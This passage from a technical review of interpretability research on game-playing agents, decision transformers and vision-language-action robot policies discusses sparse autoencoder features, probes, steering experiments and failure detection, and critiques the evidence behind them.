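The plus and minus signs mark the good line and the worse line. The first part is zero when the common features are equal in both lines. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both. A differentiating feature with activations of 3 and 0 adds nothing to the second part, while one with activations of 3 and 2 adds 6.

The separation hardly worked. A probe for distinguishing good lines from worse ones had an F1 score of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, although Poupart's text ranks the two in the opposite order from the published scores. Some features responded mainly to one square, such as a1, and others to a single line of play, like entries in a lookup table. Poupart chose the interpretable examples by hand.

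### Small agents trained by reward

Sparse autoencoders have added little in the small convolutional agents. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on the 32 activations at each square of their Sokoban agent. They found features for targets, boxes on targets and the agent's next move, but single channels represented these too. On average, the features for the next move had F1 scores 5.9 points lower than the corresponding channels. For a move to the left, the channel scored 85.1%, a linear probe 85.0% and the autoencoder feature 76.2%.

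This network may need little superposition because it stores facts about each square at that square's position, so it doesn't need a separate direction for each location. The same may be true of the CoinRun agent, where factorising the activations mostly returned single channels. But this can't be the whole explanation, because autoencoders also failed to separate the items in the multi-target maze agent, whose channels respond to all of them.

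The results are more positive for a small transformer. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent trained first to imitate a scripted program and then with advantage actor-critic on a sorting game. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket each shape belongs in, and the agent's only feedback is whether each move was accepted. The agent typically tries one rule and switches to the other if the first move fails. One feature is active when the agent opens an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move is correct about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing a rule.

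For each concept, Tan and colleagues grouped all the features with a precision of at least 80%. The groups for buckets had a recall of 100% but a combined precision of only 51.3%, because each group includes the false positives of all its features. Suppose ten features are all active on the same eight correct decisions, and each is also active on two wrong decisions that the others are not. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but the group is active on eight correct decisions and 20 wrong ones, so its precision is 29%. Training included a loss for predicting the agent's action scores from the features, so it is not surprising that they encode the chosen bucket. The study did not intervene on the features.

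### Narrow data, repeated features and idle labels

A dictionary can only learn from the states in its training data, and a trained agent may visit few kinds of state. This can produce lookup-table features like Poupart's. Testing on whole games absent from the autoencoder's training data would expose such features better than testing on held-out positions, which may come from the same games as the training positions. Tan and colleagues' agent faced only two rules, so a feature for "testing a rule" could equally represent one particular opening move.

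Board games can require repeated features. For example, a transformer that reads a list of moves may need separate features for a knight on f3 and a knight on g3. Leela and the Sokoban agent avoid this because the same dictionary applies to every square, but Leela's features still repeat across layers. The three features that carry the bishop's control are in layers 1, 7 and 8, and their output directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Removing any one of them has little effect. Steering against them at double strength cut the mating move's probability to 0.7%, but this reverses their contribution instead of just removing it, so it probably exaggerates how much Leela depends on them.

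As with a probe, a correct label doesn't show that the feature affects the move. Leela's feature for squares of the king's colour has perfect precision, but it may not affect most decisions.

Steering can also make a feature look more important than it is. A feature close to the output, such as the one for the target square in Leela's layer 14, may do little more than raise one move's logit. Steering that feature would then change the output regardless of how the network chose its move.

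## Action-predicting transformers and robot policies

Most of the agents discussed so far learned by trial and error, but a policy can also learn by imitation. Engineers record an existing agent or a human operator, then train a transformer to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers have studied such models in tiny grid worlds and, more recently, have studied robot policies with billions of parameters.

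### Asking for a return

A decision transformer reads an episode as a sequence of three kinds of token:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here sₜ is the state or observation, aₜ is the action, and Rₜ is the return-to-go, the total reward from step t to the end of the recorded episode. In training, the model receives everything up to sₜ and learns to give the recorded action aₜ a high probability. To make it play, the user sets R₁ to a desired return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the user asks for 5 and the first action earns 2, R₂ is 3.

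One network can therefore play well or badly depending on the return requested, which is why Joseph Bloom's post *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes these models as simulators as well as agents. Achieving the exact return requested is hard. In many grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). With a limit of 100 steps, a return of 0.91 requires arriving after exactly 10 steps and a return of 0.55 after exactly 50, so the model would have to learn to delay reaching the goal.

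Asking a model for a high return also does not guarantee good play. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 10 5% of the time and otherwise nothing. Every recorded episode with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble, even though the gamble earns only 0.5 on average.

### Circuits in small grid worlds

Bloom first looked for the parts of a small decision transformer that connect the desired return to the action. In the comments on *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a reader asked whether requesting a return of −1 only added a leftward bias to the behaviour for a return of 1. Bloom replied that the model behaved characteristically differently. A reader who already expected behaviours to depend on context was surprised by how clearly the ablations located them in particular components. The grid encoding could have distorted these results,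 but a better encoding gave mostly similar ones that were slightly easier to interpret.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, a three-layer transformer trained on a task that requires memory. The player sees an object at the start and must later go to the matching object in one of two places. A transformer has no recurrent memory, but the first observation stays in its input, so attention heads can copy information from that observation's token to the token where the model predicts the turn.

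Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, examined how the model embeds its observations and found directions that represent task-relevant facts, such as which object is in view. They used these directions to design observations with extra objects that made the model mistake what it was seeing. Editing the direction itself had the same effect, so the feature influences the model's choice. Bloom and Bailey consider the basic results solid but are less sure how they bear on superposition or on language models.

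### What imitation changes

MemoryDT learned from a recurrent agent trained by reward. Its training data included actions sampled from that agent at temperatures of 1 and 5. Temperature divides the logits before they become probabilities. If the correct turn has a logit of 4 and the wrong turn 0, the agent turns correctly 98% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at temperature 5. A model that imitates the agent at temperature 5 should predict mistakes, so a wrong turn may be an accurate prediction rather than a failure of memory.

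This makes goals harder to identify. A direction for "the matching object is on the left" might represent MemoryDT's own target or its prediction of where another agent will go, and both lead to the same output. The training objective also doesn't reward the model for representing which action is best when the recorded agent didn't represent it either. The imitator's mistakes can also lead to states missing from the recordings, as with VIPER's decision trees. Trial-and-error training visits those states and can correct the policy there.

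### Joint movements without labels

The grid-world actions have names, such as "turn left". In continuous control, an action is a list of numbers, usually joint torques or target positions. No single number means "reach for the cup", so researchers have to get their labels from another source.

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a network to control a simulated rat with 38 degrees of freedom in four tasks, including jumping over gaps and foraging in a maze. They compared the network's activations across tasks and types of movement, as neuroscientists might compare recordings from a real animal. Some of the activity encoded the strategy for a particular task, and some encoded the body's movements in much the same way across tasks. These comparisons don't test whether the strategy activity selects the movements.

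In *A Virtual Rodent Predicts the Structure of Neural Activity Across Behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the recorded movements of real rats. Its activations predicted activity in the rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum better than any measured feature of the movements. This suggests that the network and the rats' brains solve a similar control problem, but it doesn't show how the network's weights solve it.

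Labels can also come from the trajectory. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reduce a robot hand's path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce it within a set error. These points often mark moments such as a grasp or a release. The researchers group similar moments and look for features whose activation changes at them. The method misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

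### From a vision-language model to a robot controller

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text. It then learns from robot demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's movements, given camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate".

OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs each action as seven tokens, the way a language model outputs words. Each token selects one of 256 intervals for one number in the action. π0.5, which has about 3 billion parameters, generates actions with a separate network called an action expert. This network uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a sequence of future actions. Researchers often test both models, usually in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

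### Words in the feed-forward layers

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether concepts from the language model survive this training. Each feed-forward layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its value vector. In models that use action tokens, the output head can turn each value vector into a ranking of words and action tokens. One vector in a π0 model, for example, favours "tough", "strength" and "strongest".

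The researchers sampled ten value vectors per layer from the π0 model and from PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Meaningful vectors were about equally common in the two models. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer of π0, most often in the last. Further training on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations, mostly changed the action tokens.

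Word meanings may survive partly because training a model to predict actions does little to erase directions that the model never uses. They could therefore remain in the weights without affecting the robot.

Häon and colleagues therefore tested the directions by steering. They picked 10 or 20 neurons whose vectors favoured words like "fast" or "slow", and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA attempted ten long LIBERO tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The standardised effect size ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the difference was large in some settings and absent or slightly reversed in others. Because this compares two edits, it doesn't show how much either one changed the original behaviour. The measure was displacement, which can also increase when the robot strays from the task.

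The neurons' effect also depended on their layer. Neurons for "up" produced an average displacement of 0.086 when they came from the later half of the layers, compared with 0.007 for the earlier half. The researchers warn that one group of neurons can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

### Probes that correct the activations

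Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a measured quantity, such as the hand's position, instead of a word. They average a layer's activations over all tokens and fit a linear probe. Across four models, probes recovered the hand's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00, but recovered the coming movement less well, especially in models trained on real-world data. Predicting the movement is the more demanding test, because in models that receive the robot's position as an input, the probe for position may only be reading it back.

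The probe also determines the edit. If it predicts ξ̂ = w·x + b and the user wants at least ξ_min, the smallest change to the averaged activations that achieves this according to the probe is

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) w / ‖w‖²

Suppose the probe predicts a lift of 0.08 m, the user wants 0.20 m, and the probe's weights are w = (0.3, 0.4). Then ‖w‖² is 0.25 and the edit u is 0.12 × (0.3, 0.4)/0.25 = (0.144, 0.192), which raises the prediction to 0.20 m. If the prediction is already within the desired range, the edit is zero. By contrast, Häon and colleagues' method applies the same activation at every step, whether or not the robot needs correcting.

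In LIBERO, this method kept π0.5's lift within a specified limit much more often than rewording the instruction did, and the robot still usually completed its task. Rewording satisfied a 10 cm maximum in about 74% of runs but never satisfied a 20 cm minimum. Clipping the robot's commanded movement also worked well, so the probe is more useful for choices that have no simple formula, such as how to pick up a wine bottle. The original policy gripped the bottle's base in 28% of runs, and the edited policy did so in 73%.

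### General and memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They could interpret 95 of 120 sampled features, but many of these responded only to one scene or one recorded episode. To estimate how many features are general, they labelled 30 by hand and trained a classifier on properties such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active and how often it switches on.

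| Model and training data | Features classified as general |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one part of LIBERO | 0.45% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 10.8% |

The increase with more varied data is consistent with the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun, but the OpenVLA row also involves a different architecture and uses the classifier fitted to π0.5.

The general features can control movement. When the researchers strengthened one that is normally active just before a grasp, the simulated arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. The researchers tested each feature on three tasks.

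*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* challenges the conclusion that most features are memorised. Its method, MIND, trains the autoencoder on individual tokens, whereas Swann and colleagues first average all the tokens from a moment. MIND accepts a feature's name only if precision stays at 90% or more in new episodes and the feature meets a minimum recall. Several OpenVLA features passed this test even on a task the autoencoder was not trained on, but single neurons and random directions did not.

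The two results are compatible because Swann and colleagues estimate what fraction of all features is general, while MIND checks whether particular concepts have at least one reliable feature. A dictionary of 2,000 features could be 98% memorised and still contain 40 general ones.

MIND also shows that a feature's name, even when correct, doesn't always predict the effect of editing it. In OpenVLA, holding a motion feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 concepts, raising the share of such steps from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, a feature for moving in the positive x direction reduced such movements from 36% of steps to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The feature affects the right axis, but with the opposite sign. Directions found by supervised probes also had a reversed effect on the output, so the autoencoder is not the cause.

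*Beyond Task Success* (2026) further divides general features into those that respond to the current situation and those that predict a later state or action. This distinction matters when looking for plans, because a feature that is active during a grasp may not represent the grasp before it happens.

### When a good reconstruction breaks the robot

Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot act. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tested.

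Their explanation is that small errors can move OpenVLA's output from one of its 256 intervals to another. Failed runs usually ended with the robot almost still, and because the camera image then stopped changing, the policy stayed in that state. A flow-based model outputs continuous numbers, so a small error produces a slightly different movement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output format, because the two models differ in many other ways.

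Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by adding only the change that an edit makes to the reconstruction, which leaves the unexplained part of the activations in place. With this method, editing single features affected OpenVLA's success rate but had little effect in π0.5's vision-language part. In π0.5's action expert, editing almost any set of strongly active features led to failure, so a drop in success shows that the expert is sensitive to the edit but reveals little about what the edited feature means.

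### Whether the instruction controls the movement

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran several models without the instruction. The table compares LIBERO tasks where the scene usually reveals what to do with tasks where the same scene allows several goals.

| Model | Clear scene, with instruction | Clear scene, without | Ambiguous scene, with instruction | Ambiguous scene, without |
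|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that these models use language mainly when the image leaves the goal unclear. This fits OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, better than it fits π0.5. Without an instruction, π0.5 lost about two thirds of its successes even in scenes where the image made the goal clear. Some of that loss may have occurred because an empty instruction is unusual input, rather than because the model lacked information. Another model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 episodes in clear scenes when given no instruction, and it also failed when given a one-word or irrelevant instruction.

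When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 episodes. Yet probes identified the type of instruction from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Language information can therefore still be decoded after robot training, but the policy may not use it.

In the same study, the researchers recorded π0.5's activations during task A, then wrote them into its action expert while the model was given the scene and instruction for task B. Its movements followed task A 99.6% of the time, and it completed task B in only 2.6% of 1,968 episodes. They infer that the activations hold a motor program tied to fixed coordinates rather than a concept such as "pick up the cup".

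This inference is doubtful because they overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at all the positions from which the model computes its action. That comes close to copying the recorded action, so even a policy with an excellent concept of a cup would repeat the old movement. To test for a concept, they would have to copy activations from before the policy has combined the goal with the scene.

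In a better test, Grant and colleagues gave the robot no instruction and edited only the instruction's positions in the vision-language part. In four of five models, this edit made the robot choose the right goal again, while matched random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. This is good evidence that a representation of the goal influences movement. They also cite an earlier study that used a sparse autoencoder trained on text to steer a robot's gripper.

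### Tests on physical robots

The hardware experiments by Buurmeijer and colleagues are the best evidence that these edits work outside simulation. They ran π0.5 on a real arm 50 times per method for each task. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice.

| Preferred choice | Original policy | Reworded instruction | Word-based steering | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
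| Hold a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot always managed to pick up the object it chose, so the edits changed its choice without destroying its skill. It is less clear whether the probe detects the banana or whichever object is on that side. The researchers fitted it on the 50 runs of the original policy for the same task, and the objects' positions may not have varied enough to separate the two. If so, swapping the banana and the fork would show which one the edit controls.

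Word-based steering has weaker support. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on a small set of demonstrations in which an arm carried a toy at different heights. Activating six "low" neurons gave the lowest paths over ten runs, but activating the "high" neurons made little difference. This matches the later simulation result, in which the method could enforce an upper limit on lift but not a lower one. In their test of "slow" and "fast", the robot carried out only the original policy's actions while the steered models calculated the actions they would have taken, so the test was not closed-loop. The "slow" edit produced smaller predicted movements, but the test did not show whether a robot running on it would finish the task.

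Grant and colleagues repeated the copying experiment on a physical robot arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. Copied activations made the arm perform the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none of 49 without copying. When they moved the target 10–15 cm, the arm went to the target's old position in all 50 runs. They had also reused the random numbers from which the flow process started, so the edited policy had almost everything it needed to reproduce the recorded movement. The copying works on hardware, but the claim about how the policy represents objects remains unproven.

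There is less hardware evidence for sparse features. Jin and colleagues found that editing single features changed a real robot's motion in ways that success rates did not reflect, but they could not isolate what each feature controls. Grant and colleagues report that features studied by Swann's group also steered which object π0.5 chose on a real arm when the instruction was empty.

On a physical robot, MIND has so far been used only to read features, not to edit them. In simulation, its alarm separated π0.5's failures from successes almost perfectly. On the real arm, the main version did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator cut off failing attempts after about two seconds. A variant chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. Explaining failures was harder. Even in simulation, a language model reading the active features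 named the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla also found that the confidence with which a probe could read the direction of π0.5's next movement was a warning sign in simulation.
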